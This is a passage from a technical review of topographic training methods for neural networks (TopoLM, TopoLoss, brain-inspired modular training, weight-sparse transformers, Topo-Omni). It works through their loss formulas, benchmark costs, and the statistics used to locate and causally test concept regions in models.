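The shuffling prevents a shortcut in which one spatial pattern carries through the whole network. This happened when Rathi and colleagues trained a version without shuffling, because the residual stream carries its numbers from block to block in fixed slots. But shuffling also means that a concept's patch in one layer has no fixed relation to its patch in the next. They list this as a limitation, since the brain has a continuous surface. Topo-Omni, the later multimodal model with one sheet for all its layers, doesn't have this problem.

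For each sheet k, the spatial loss is

SL_k = ½ (1 − corr(r_k, d_k))

Here r_k lists the correlation between the activations of every pair of units on the current batch of text, d_k lists the inverse of the distance between the units in each pair, and corr is the Pearson correlation between the two lists. The loss is 0 if the correlations follow inverse distance perfectly, about 0.5 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

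Suppose three units a, b and c sit in a row, with correlations of 0.6 between a and b, 0.6 between b and c, and 0.2 between a and c. In the order a, b, c, the neighbouring pairs are at distance 1 and the outer pair is at distance 2, so the inverse distances are 1, 1 and 0.5. The inverse distances rise and fall exactly with the correlations, so the loss is 0. In the order a, c, b, the weakly correlated a and c are neighbours, while the strongly correlated a and b are at the ends. The correlation between the list of inverse distances and the list of unit correlations is then −0.5, and the loss is 0.75.

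This example also shows how TopoLM's loss differs from TopoLoss. A layer of identical units would satisfy TopoLoss perfectly but would not lower TopoLM's loss, because if every pair of units correlates equally, the correlations can't vary with distance. The model therefore needs some units that respond differently from others.

A sheet of 784 units has 306,936 pairs. To save computation, Rathi and colleagues pick five random neighbourhoods per sheet for each batch and average the loss over them. Each neighbourhood extends five units from its centre in every direction, so it contains at most 11 by 11 units and 7,260 pairs. The loss therefore applies only to local order, and two distant patches may respond to the same thing without penalty.

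The full training loss is the next-token loss plus the spatial terms, each weighted by 2.5. Rathi and colleagues chose that value after an extensive search. Lower weights gave too little spatial order, while higher ones harmed performance and kept useful representations from forming.

They trained TopoLM and a control without the spatial loss on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the same dataset and number of tokens that Deb and colleagues used for their NanoGPT models. TopoLM's final next-token loss on held-out text was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the control. Its perplexity was therefore about 12% higher (21.7 compared with 19.4).

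On BLiMP, a test of grammatical sentence pairs, TopoLM scored 0.71 and the control 0.76. Guessing scores 0.50, so TopoLM's margin over guessing was about a fifth smaller than the control's. On GLUE, TopoLM did better than the control, scoring 0.68 to 0.65. Rathi and colleagues fine-tuned both models for GLUE and kept TopoLM's spatial loss on. They suggest that the spatial loss may have reduced overfitting, which is a reasonable guess for small training sets.

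The third measure, Brain-Score, matters most to neuroscientists. It tests how well a linear model can predict people's brain activity from the language model's activations when both receive the same sentences. Averaged over four sets of recordings, TopoLM scored 0.78 and the control 0.80, a difference that was not statistically significant. TopoLM did better on two of the sets and worse on the other two.

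The spatially ordered model had a higher loss on held-out text and a lower BLiMP score than the model without spatial order, which is evidence against Rathi and colleagues' conclusion that spatial order barely harms performance. They trained only one model of each kind, so the random seed could explain part of either gap, but a difference of 0.11 in next-token loss is large for two otherwise identical models.

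### Activations or weights

TopoLM and TopoLoss both aim for a sheet on which neighbouring units behave alike, but they use different constraints. TopoLM constrains activations, which depend on the text. Suppose two neighbouring units have read weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two numbers they read always rise and fall together in the training text. The units' activations then correlate perfectly, which satisfies TopoLM's loss. If the two numbers no longer move together in a new kind of text, the units' activations no longer correlate either, and a map made from the training text becomes inaccurate.

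Similar read weights limit how much two units' dot products can differ on any text. If the weights are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the dot products differ by 0.1 times the difference between the two input numbers. Biases and the nonlinear function can still separate the units' activations, but only to a limited extent. Having a limit that applies to any text is an advantage for safety uses, where the texts of most interest may be unlike the training data.

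Researchers search for a concept's region by measuring activations, so a loss on activations acts directly on what they measure. A penalty on weights also limits the model unnecessarily, because it restricts how the model can respond to inputs that never occur.

The two methods also affect different sides of the feed-forward layer. TopoLoss doesn't constrain the write weights, while TopoLM spatially orders the layer's outputs to the residual stream, so its loss shapes those weights too. Each patch on a TopoLM sheet is therefore a group of these outputs, and adjusting it might be a better way to change the model's behaviour. The benchmark scores can't show whether it is, because they only measure how much the spatial order reduces performance.

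### Charging for the length of connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, started from the observation that a brain pays for long connections in energy, space and delay, while an artificial network pays nothing. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a place in space and adds a cost for each connection:

ℓ_w = Σ d |w|

The sum runs over all connections, w is a connection's weight and d its length. In the two-dimensional version, the units of a layer sit in a row and the layers lie one above another. A connection between horizontal positions x and x′ has length

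d = A |x − x′| + y*

where y* is the gap between layers and A sets how much sideways distance matters. The total loss is

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ (ℓ_w + ℓ_b)

Here ℓ_pred is the usual prediction loss, ℓ_b is a similar penalty for the biases, and λ sets the strength of both the weight and bias penalties. If A is 0, all connections between adjacent layers are equally long and the weight penalty becomes ordinary L1 regularization, a standard technique that pushes many weights towards zero. If A is positive, the penalty pushes hardest on weights that connect units far apart sideways.

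Gradient descent alone often gets stuck with a few strong, long connections, so the method also swaps the positions of units within a layer. For example, suppose units a and b are at positions 0 and 1 in one layer, and feed units c and d at positions 0 and 1 in the next. If A and y* both equal 1, a straight connection has length 1 and a diagonal one has length 2. The weights are 3 from a to d, 2 from b to c, 0.5 from a to c, and 0 from b to d. The penalty is then 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5.

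Suppose c and d swap places, each keeping all its weights. The two strong connections become straight and the weak one becomes diagonal, so the cost is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The network still computes the same function. Gradient descent would have to exchange the roles of c and d gradually to reach the same layout, and the network would predict worse halfway through the exchange.

The method ranks the units in a layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights and tries to move only the top few, because trying every possible order would take far too long. Each of these units swaps places with whichever unit in the layer lowers the penalty most, if any does. In the experiments, this procedure ran every 200 training steps.

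The connection-length penalty encourages units that communicate to be close together, whereas TopoLoss and TopoLM encourage neighbouring units to respond alike. As a side effect, units with the same function also tend to gather, because they share inputs and outputs.

### Results on small networks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on small problems that took at most two hours to run on a laptop processor. One network had to compute two formulas, each involving a different pair of inputs, and it split into two separate halves, visible in a drawing of its connections. Another learned addition modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock, and formed three visible modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

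Liu and colleagues compare the three modules to voters. But a majority vote of three would usually come out the same without one voter, so each module probably supplies part of the evidence. Either way, this test shows that the network needs each visible module, which a picture alone does not show.

Performance dropped slightly on classification and more on formula fitting. Accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and accuracy on three other classification tasks stayed at 100%. On the three formula-fitting tasks, the error grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, although it was already tiny.

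One of the experiments used a transformer with two layers, a single attention head and a residual stream of 32 numbers. It worked on numbers rather than language. Given an example pair related by y = wx, followed by a new x, it had to predict the new y. The trained network was sparse enough that the active units were visible at a glance, and its error rose from 0.00007 to 0.00018. But no single unit determined the value of w. Several units correlated with it, and pairs of units encoded it nonlinearly.

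The transformer also revealed two obstacles to using the method in a GPT. First, the residual stream links all the blocks, so every layer that reads from it or adds to it must share one order, and a swap that shortens connections in one block may lengthen them in another. Second, Liu and colleagues removed layer normalisation because it works against sparsity. This step rescales the residual stream before each part of a block. Their small model worked without it, but large GPTs rely on such a step for stable training. Liu and colleagues list language models as future work.

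The layout also varies between training runs. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the addition network's starting weights, the modules stayed in mostly the same positions, but the connections near the output were quite different. Other random seeds also gave different arrangements, all with a similar tree-like shape. Researchers would therefore have to map each trained model separately.

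In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the length cost creates the map or whether any sparse network would have one. They used a recurrent network, which updates the same layer of units at every time step. It had 400 units on a 20-by-20 grid and learned 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. They grouped the units by the tasks that made their activity vary, then counted the units with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours. As a baseline, they shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. Only the network with the length cost had clearly fewer isolated units than its shuffled versions. The network with a plain L1 penalty was sparse, but its groups were scattered no differently from chance.

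### A test with automated circuit discovery

A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. Automated circuit discovery finds one by running activation patching on unit after unit and keeping those that matter most. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a spatial layout makes circuits easier to find. The study trained the same small network design on MNIST digit recognition in five ways: with no penalty, L1 alone, L1 and the length cost, L1 and swaps, and all three together (the full method).

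One task was to find the units that detect closed circles. Nainani paired images of 8s with 3s and 6s with 5s, because the digits in each pair differ mainly in whether a loop is closed. The score was the gap between the circuit's outputs and the original network's, so lower is better. The full method scored 1.27, L1 alone 2.34, and the network without a penalty 8.94.

On a second task, detecting straight lines, the full method scored 1.33 and L1 alone scored 1.38, each with a margin of error of about 0.3. The unpenalised network scored 7.12. So most of the improvement comes from sparsity, and the layout adds a measurable benefit only on the first task. The margins reflect variation across repeated samples of images but not across training runs, so they understate the uncertainty.

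Nainani also reports faster discovery, but the gain was small. The search for the circle circuit took 93.8 seconds with the full method and 95.4 seconds with no penalty. A search that tries every unit takes about the same time however the units are arranged. A layout would save time only if the search used it, for example by testing whole patches first. Training with swaps needed almost 1.5 times the memory and took much longer. These results all come from image networks without attention, and Nainani suggests transformers as a next step.

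### Few connections and no layout

If sparsity provides most of the benefit, a designer might drop the layout and pursue sparsity alone. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights kept over the first half of training, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit can then read from and write to only a few numbers in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

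To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. At the same next-token loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

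The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One feed-forward unit in the first block responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark.

In another task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and the model did then close nested lists wrongly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar mechanism.

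They also made a first attempt to apply such findings to a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

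Sparse models need far more computing power than any of the spatial methods. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, and expect that they will probably never match the most capable systems. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. In the harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also have other functions.

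*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models, including the small open language model Pythia-70m.

None of this gives a unit's position any meaning. The two feed-forward units in the string circuit are numbered 985 and 460, but swapping those numbers with any others would not affect the model or its sparsity. A researcher can list the units that handle quotation marks but can't point to an area that contains them. One could still arrange a finished sparse model using the swaps from brain-inspired modular training, which leave its outputs unchanged. Having few connections should make it easier to keep them short.

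The table compares these methods with TopoLoss.

| Method | What training constrains | What gets a position | Cost compared with a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLoss | Read weights vary smoothly over a sheet | Feed-forward units in c_fc | Slightly lower BLiMP scores; higher next-token loss at strong settings |
| Topoformer | Which queries meet which keys, and which values reach which outputs | Queries, keys, values and outputs of attention | GLUE 75.3 against 76.9 (BERT with one head) |
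| TopoLM | Correlation between activations follows inverse distance | Outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts | BLiMP 0.71 against 0.76; next-token loss 3.08 against 2.97 |
| Brain-inspired modular training | Length times size of each connection | All units | MNIST accuracy 98.0% against 98.5%; no language model tested |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Number of nonzero weights | Nothing | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for similar ability |

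## Finding the region that responds to a concept

Training with a spatial penalty produces an orderly sheet of units, but nobody knows in advance which patch will respond to French or to medical vocabulary. Researchers find it with a method from neuroscience called a functional localiser. Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists locate them in each volunteer by comparing brain activity during real sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. In a language model, researchers run texts with and without the concept and look for units whose activations differ between the two sets.

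### From two sets of texts to a map

A unit has one activation for every token, so the researcher first averages these to get one number per text, as Binhuraib and colleagues did. The unit's selectivity is then the t-value of the difference between the two sets of texts. Deb and colleagues give the formula as

t = (μ_c − μ_o) / √(σ_c²/N_c + σ_o²/N_o)

Here μ_c is the unit's mean activation on the texts with the concept, σ_c is the standard deviation of those activations, and N_c is the number of those texts. The subscript o marks the same quantities for the other texts. The numerator is the unit's extra response to the concept, and the denominator is how much that difference would typically vary from one sample of texts to another.

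Suppose a unit's mean activation is 0.8 on 200 French texts and 0.5 on 200 English ones, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in both sets. The difference is 0.3 and the denominator is √(0.36/200 + 0.36/200) = 0.06, so t = 0.3/0.06 = 5. If the unit responded equally to both languages, a t-value this far from zero would occur less than once in a million tests. Colouring every position on the sheet by its unit's t-value gives a selectivity map, on which a region appears as a patch of one colour.

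A high t-value doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference, because t also grows with the square root of the number of texts. With 20,000 texts in each set, the same unit would have a t-value of 50, even though its two means would still be only half a standard deviation apart. If its activations follow a bell curve, even the best cut-off would identify the language of a single text correctly only about 60% of the time.

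Averaging activations over a text can also hide a concept expressed in only one word. A unit with an activation of 10 on a one-token insult and 0 on the other 19 tokens averages only 0.5.

### Thousands of tests at once

The c_fc layers of GPT-Neo-125M have 36,864 units in total. At the usual 5% significance level, about 1,840 of them would falsely appear selective on a coloured map even if no unit responded to the concept.

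The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that a unit passes only if its p-value is below about 1.4 in a million. The unit in the example would barely pass. The stricter threshold makes even one false hit unlikely, but it also rejects many units with a real but weaker preference.

Rathi et al. and AlKhamissi et al. instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the units that pass. They rank the units by p-value, smallest first, and find the last rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/36,864. Every unit up to that rank passes. If 1,000 units pass, the last of them has a p-value of at most 0.0014, and no more than about 50 of the 1,000 should be false hits.

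Picking the units with the highest t-values also makes the region's response look stronger than it is. If no unit responded to the concept at all, the top 1% would still have an average t-value of about 2.7 on the texts used to pick them, and about zero on new texts. The strength of a region therefore has to be measured on texts that weren't used to find it. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this for their visual regions, locating them with half of the stimulus runs and measuring their responses on the other half.

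To group selective units into regions, Rathi and colleagues start from the most selective unit in a layer and repeatedly add its most selective neighbour until they reach the significance threshold. They start again elsewhere on the sheet, then discard any region with fewer than ten units.

Ten adjacent false hits would be extremely unlikely in an ordinary GPT, but they are much less surprising in a topographic model because neighbouring units respond alike. If one unit responds more to the chosen texts by chance, the units around it probably do too. The size of a patch is therefore weak evidence that it responds to the concept. One check is to shuffle the labels on the texts many times and see how large the patches get by chance.

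### Measuring how clustered a map is

Moran's I, a statistic from geography, measures how far neighbouring positions on a map have similar values:

I = (N/W) · Σ_ij w_ij (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄) / Σ_i (x_i − x̄)²

N is the number of units, x_i is the t-value of unit i, and x̄ is the mean t-value. The weight w_ij is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the weights. Rathi and colleagues count diagonally adjacent units as neighbours, so a unit away from the edge has eight. A product in the numerator's sum is positive when both neighbours are above the mean or both are below it. Scores near 1 indicate strong clustering, scores near 0 indicate a random arrangement, and negative scores indicate that unlike values sit side by side.

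Suppose six units in a row have t-values 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 2, so every deviation is +2 or −2. Of the five neighbouring pairs, four contribute +4 and one contributes −4, for a total of 12. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the top sum is 24 and W is 10. The bottom sum is also 24, so I = (6/10) × (24/24) = 0.6. The same values in the order 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0 give I = −1.

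The smoothness score describes how a whole sheet behaves on general text, and Moran's I describes the map of one concept, but neither can establish that a concept has a region. Rathi and colleagues tested Topoformer's BERT model on a contrast between verbs and nouns and found a Moran's I of 0.66, although only about 11% of the units were significantly selective. On a second set of words, Moran's I was still 0.60 even though no unit was significantly selective. Because the sheet is smooth, the map of almost any contrast will be smooth too, even if the differences are mostly due to chance.

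Blurring the model's activations before computing the t-values raises the score further. Rathi and colleagues did this to imitate a brain scanner, which records the combined activity of many cells at each point. The table gives their scores for TopoLM and its control.

| Contrast | TopoLM | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs against nouns | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Verbs against nouns, after blurring | 0.81 | 0.60 |
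| Concrete verbs against concrete nouns | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Abstract verbs against abstract nouns | 0.23 | 0.12 |

After blurring, the control scores higher than unblurred TopoLM. Blurring is reasonable for a comparison with brain scans, where the same contrast scored 0.96. But the unblurred map is better for finding which units respond to a concept, since blurring can produce patches even in a model with no spatial order.

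### Concept maps in language models

TopoLM's verb and noun clusters are the best-measured concept regions in a GPT-style model. The test words came from a brain-imaging study with 288 pairs of verbs and 288 pairs of nouns. Every verb in that study followed "to" and every noun followed "the", so the model could have been responding to "to" and "the" instead. When Rathi and colleagues removed these two words, the clusters became more distinct.

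Rathi and colleagues then used a second set with 40 words of each kind. Concrete verbs such as "knit" and "poke" formed clear clusters when compared with concrete nouns such as "rice" and "goose". Abstract verbs such as "heal" and "dwell" hardly separated from abstract nouns such as "clue" and "guide". This interested them because brain scans show a similar difference. For interpretability, the result suggests that the "verb region" may respond to physical actions, since a region for verbs as a grammatical class should also respond to abstract verbs.

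Binhuraib and colleagues tested Topoformer's BERT model on eight sets of 76 sentences, each split evenly between two conditions. The first four sets compared:

- intact sentences with scrambled ones
- sentences about animate and inanimate things
- concrete and abstract sentences
- sentences about seeing and about moving

All four produced strong, spatially organised selectivity in the keys of the last layer, and the patterns differed from one contrast to another.

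The other four sets used pairs of nearly identical sentences. One compared "A sunflower has yellow petals" with "A peanut has yellow petals", and the rest tested grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. Selectivity was weak in these four sets, but how weak can be hard to see in the published maps because the two groups use different colour scales. The strongest colour stands for a p-value of one in ten billion in the first group but only one in a hundred in the second, a level that one unit in a hundred would reach by chance.

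Binhuraib and colleagues also trained a classifier on the whole layer's activations to distinguish the two conditions. On one grammar set it was right only 18% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They attribute this to overfitting. The design of the sets may have contributed, because the training sentence most similar to a test sentence was often its partner, which has the opposite label. The accuracies are also rough, because each test used only about 15 held-out sentences from a set of 76.

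Even where selectivity was strong, the layer's average activations on animate and inanimate sentences were very similar, and the map showed small deviations from this shared pattern. Models without a layout behaved the same way, and Binhuraib and colleagues say that polysemantic units remain a problem. In a model with a layout, a region for animacy is therefore a patch that responds slightly more to animate sentences but is also active on other text.

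The evidence for concept regions in TopoNets is weaker than the evidence for TopoLM's clusters. The project's web page presents category-selective regions in GPT-Neo-125M, but the main text of the conference paper maps categories only in image models. A team member also wrote in a public comment that the team had located regions in their GPTs for toxic concepts related to racism, politics and similar subjects. That claim rests on an announcement and the comment.

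For language, the paper's main text maps how far back each unit's response reaches. Deb and colleagues swapped words in a text and measured how much a unit's activation changed depending on the distance Δ to the swap. They fitted this curve to the change:

θ(Δ) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

The first term is a power law, which falls slowly, and the second is an exponential, which falls fast. If a and b are both 1, then at a distance of nine words the power law has fallen to a tenth of its starting value and the exponential to about a ten-thousandth. The number c sets how much each term contributes. Most units in the early layers had short, exponential windows, while longer, power-law windows were common in the middle layers. The maps contained patches of short-range and long-range units, as well as a cluster that fitted neither curve.

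These windows show that a sheet can be organised by something other than topic. Units differ in many ways, but a sheet has only two dimensions, so units that respond to the same concept over different spans of text may end up far apart. A search for one compact region per concept could then miss some of these units.

### Topo-Omni

Topo-Omni has a much larger sheet, covering 32 layers for vision, 32 for sound and 36 for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues added a square matrix W after each layer of the pretrained Qwen model to convert the layer's output into positions on the sheet, and a second matrix to convert them back. W starts out almost equal to the identity matrix, which would leave the output unchanged, and the spatial loss gradually reshapes it. A unit on this sheet is therefore a learned mixture of the numbers in the residual stream, whereas a unit on a TopoNet's sheet is a single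 feed-forward unit.

They fine-tuned the model on 4,364 videos, training it to predict captions written by the original model so that its abilities would stay the same. On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.8%, compared with 43.7% for a control fine-tuned without the spatial loss and 43.4% for the original. These differences are too small to be significant.

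The control also provides the clearest test of how the spatial loss affects concepts. Both models had similar numbers of selective units, with similarly strong selectivity, but these units were scattered over the sheet in the control and formed large patches in Topo-Omni. Topo-Omni had the higher clustering score on every contrast, including faces, scenes and voices. The spatial loss therefore changed where the selective units were without increasing their number or selectivity.

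The gain over the control was large for vision and hearing but much smaller for the three contrasts in higher cognition. These compared sentences with non-words, arithmetic with stories, and questions about another person's false belief with questions about an outdated photograph. The last contrast, which is meant to isolate thinking about other minds because both kinds of question require similar logic, was the weakest. No unit passed the 0.001 threshold that AlKhamissi and colleagues used elsewhere, so they relaxed it to 0.05. The region's mean responses to the two kinds of question differed by only 0.15 standard deviations. The reported t-value of 25.4 treats the region's 598 units as separate observations, although the loss trains neighbouring units to respond alike.

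AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the type of input. The cognitive tests used text alone, while the spatial loss had acted on responses to video and sound. This explanation is plausible, and fine-tuning on text would test it. Until someone runs that test, the result is a reason for caution about GPTs, which receive only text.

### What a map adds to a list

A researcher can find the units most selective for a concept, such as French, in any trained GPT by computing a t-value for each unit and sorting the results. This doesn't change the model. Software can read, amplify or switch off scattered units as easily as adjacent ones. Recording which of GPT-Neo's 36,864 c_fc units belong to a concept takes less than five kilobytes. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that similar interventions are possible in models without a layout.

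Sorting units by their selectivity for French would leave the medical units scattered, but sorting them by their similarity to each other, for example with a self-organising map, can group units for many concepts at once. This leaves the model's representations unchanged, which is an advantage for locating concepts, though Deb and colleagues object to it. The map describes the model that people actually use, and the model loses no performance. Topo-Omni's design suggests a more flexible version. Its two matrices nearly cancel out, so one could in principle freeze a finished model and train only the matrices, which would lay out mixtures of units as well as single ones.

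Sorting the control model's units would also make for a fairer comparison than the published ones. The controls for TopoLM and Topo-Omni keep their units in an arbitrary order, so they were almost certain to score low on clustering. If a sorted control's maps were nearly as orderly as the topographic model's, there would be little reason to accept any drop in performance to get that layout. If they were much less orderly, the spatial loss must have made the units themselves more alike.

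Averaging neighbouring units on a map can reduce noise, but the gain is small if their activations are strongly correlated, and neighbours in a topographic model do vary together. Suppose a researcher averages nine units like the one in the French example. If their activations varied independently from text to text, averaging would cut the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.2 and raise the t-value from 5 to 15. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, the t-value would rise only to about 5.5. Averaging is most useful in brain scans, where each measurement contains random error, whereas software reads a model's activations exactly. Averaging also doesn't require a map, because a researcher can average scattered units from a list.

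Redundancy is a better argument. Compressing a strongly smoothed TopoNet by 80% replaced a layer's 3,072 units with 588 positions. A researcher could therefore get a fair overview of such a layer by examining a fifth of its units, spread evenly over the sheet. The exact edge of a region also matters less when the units on both sides of it are similar. This benefit comes from the training, so sorting an ordinary GPT's units can't produce it.

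A map also helps people guess where to find related units. Someone who finds a unit that responds to drug names can start with the eight units around it. In an ordinary GPT, software can do a similar search by comparing the unit's read weights with those of every other unit, but it may find no close matches because ordinary training doesn't encourage them. The map is mainly a convenience for people exploring the model, who can see a whole layer at a glance and spot where two concepts overlap. It gives no advantage to an automated search that tests every unit anyway.

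### The model's concept or the labeller's

In the public discussion of TopoNets, one commenter asked whether the toxic regions reflected toxicity as the model represents it or just a cluster the researchers had chosen to call toxic. A team member replied that they had compared each unit's activations on toxic and normal texts. This explains how they found the regions but doesn't answer the question, because a t-value from this comparison shows that a unit responds differently to the two sets of texts, but not which difference between the sets is responsible.

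Toxic comments may also be shorter and more informal than normal texts, address someone as "you" more often, and mention race or politics more. A unit that responds to any of these features will get a high t-value. Suppose a region averages 0.8 on toxic texts and 0.5 on normal ones. If it also averages 0.8 on polite articles about politics, it probably responds to politics. If it averages 0.5 on those articles, political content alone doesn't explain the response, and the researcher can then test informal but friendly messages, or news reports about racism.

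Extra tests changed the interpretation of TopoLM's "language" regions. Rathi and colleagues located these regions by comparing responses to 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words. They then tested the regions on real words in scrambled order and on grammatical sentences built from invented words. The regions responded less to the invented words than to real sentences, but no less to the scrambled words. They therefore seem to respond to familiar words more than to sentences, which the original comparison couldn't have revealed.

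Careful matching reduces the problem from the start. For some of their sets, Binhuraib and colleagues matched the two conditions for number of words and predictability. Even then, a region can also respond to untested concepts. In one of the TopoNets for images, the maps for faces and bodies were so alike, with a similarity of 0.79, that someone who tested only faces would have mistaken a shared region for a face region.

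Another approach is to derive the categories from the data. AlKhamissi and colleagues grouped two-second segments of film by their content, kept the groups that produced the most distinctive responses in Topo-Omni, and then looked for matching responses in brain scans. They report previously unknown brain networks for animals and for natural landscapes. However, all 105 landscape segments came from one video about mountain biking, and all 135 animal segments came from one film, so the responses could reflect the camera work or soundtrack as much as the subjects. Here too, people named the groups after looking at the segments. The search also doesn't use the map, because it scores each group by the median t-value over all units, which doesn't depend on how the units are arranged.

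Commenters on TopoNets also worried about who chooses the label. One objected to treating politics as toxic, although the team member may have meant only toxic statements about politics. Another asked whether a company or government could use the method to find pro-union ideas and weaken them in a released model. The contrast method would work for this, as it does for any subject if someone can collect enough texts about it. It would work equally well with a list of units from an ordinary GPT as with a region on a sheet.

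## Testing whether a region drives the output

A researcher can use a region's t-values to tell which inputs make its units fire, but not whether the rest of the model uses the signal. Suppose two units fire only on French text, and one adds 3 to the score of the word "le" while the other subtracts 3. Both have high t-values, but switching them both off leaves the score unchanged. A unit's effect depends on its write weights and on the later layers, which a selectivity map leaves out.

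### Selective units and important units

Researchers have debated whether a unit's selectivity indicates its importance since at least 2018, mostly in image classifiers. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports experiments that switched off one unit at a time. Most units barely mattered, and a unit's selectivity for a class had little to do with its importance. When importance was measured only by the effect on the most affected class, its correlation with selectivity was still weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

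*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) concludes that a unit's selectivity is a reasonably good predictor of how removing it damages specific classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds made the network much worse at recognizing bed-related classes, even though removing a single unit hardly changes average accuracy over all classes. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a finding that the damaged class isn't always the one the unit was selective for.

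Most of these experiments removed single units, which may have little effect if the network has redundant units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that the results can change when researchers remove a group of units, as they would when testing a region. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training. They found that class selectivity was unnecessary and in some cases made the networks perform worse.

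To test whether a region drives the output, researchers have to intervene on it. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) describes an experiment that switched off half of the units in regions of uniform or mixed selectivity in a topographic image model. Two later studies, also with images, intervened on units chosen for particular categories.

### A penalty on differences between neighbours

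The more detailed of these two later studies is by Ranka and colleagues, who presented it at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained ViT-S, a vision transformer with 12 blocks that cuts an image into small squares and treats each square as a token. The training data was ImageNet-100, with about 127,000 images in 100 classes. To the usual classification loss they added

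L_topo = α Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²

Here w_i holds the incoming weights of unit i, the sum runs over all pairs of adjacent units on the sheet, and α sets the strength of the penalty, which they call TopoLoss. They credit the original TopoLoss to "Khosla et al.", but the *TopoNets* paper they cite is by Deb, Deb and Murty. The penalty in that paper compares the sheet with a blurred copy.

Both forms give a lower penalty when neighboring units on the sheet have similar weights. If three units in a row have one weight each, with values 1, 2 and 4, the new penalty is 1² + 2² = 5 (taking α as 1). The same weights in the order 1, 4, 2 give 3² + 2² = 13, so the penalty depends on how the weights are arranged.

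The two forms treat the size of the weights differently. Halving all three weights cuts the new penalty from 5 to 1.25 but would leave the blurred form unchanged. A model could therefore lower the new penalty just by shrinking its weights. That didn't happen in ViT-S, where the typical size of the penalised weights was 27% larger at α = 1 than without the penalty. This may be partly because a large weight adds nothing to the penalty if all its neighbours have the same value.

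Ranka and colleagues applied the penalty to the attention output matrix in every block, so the units are the 384 numbers that attention adds to the residual stream, arranged on a 16-by-24 sheet. Deb and colleagues smoothed c_fc in their GPTs, so Ranka and colleagues' study tests a different part of the network and a different kind of model.

### Patching sixteen units

Ranka and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds at each of three strengths (α = 0, 0.1 and 1). They then picked 20 classes at random and used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

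For each class, the researchers found the 16 units in the sixth layer that were most active on its images. They saved those units' activations on an image of the class, inserted them while the model processed an image of another class, and recorded how much the logit (a class's score before conversion to a probability) changed. They did the same with 16 random units, then divided the change from the chosen units by the change from the random ones. A ratio of 1 would mean the chosen units have no more influence than random ones.

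The table gives the main results. The ± figures are standard deviations over the 60 combinations of class and seed.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching ratio | 1.68 ± 0.42 | 2.27 ± 0.93 | 2.79 ± 1.24 |
| Mean distance between the 16 units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Unit monosemanticity (0 to 1) | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Active SAE features per token | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |
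| Directions holding 95% of the variation | 167 | 158 | 142 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The ratio was two-thirds higher with the strongest penalty than with no penalty. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the groups of units in a smoothed model are more "causally sufficient" for predicting a class.

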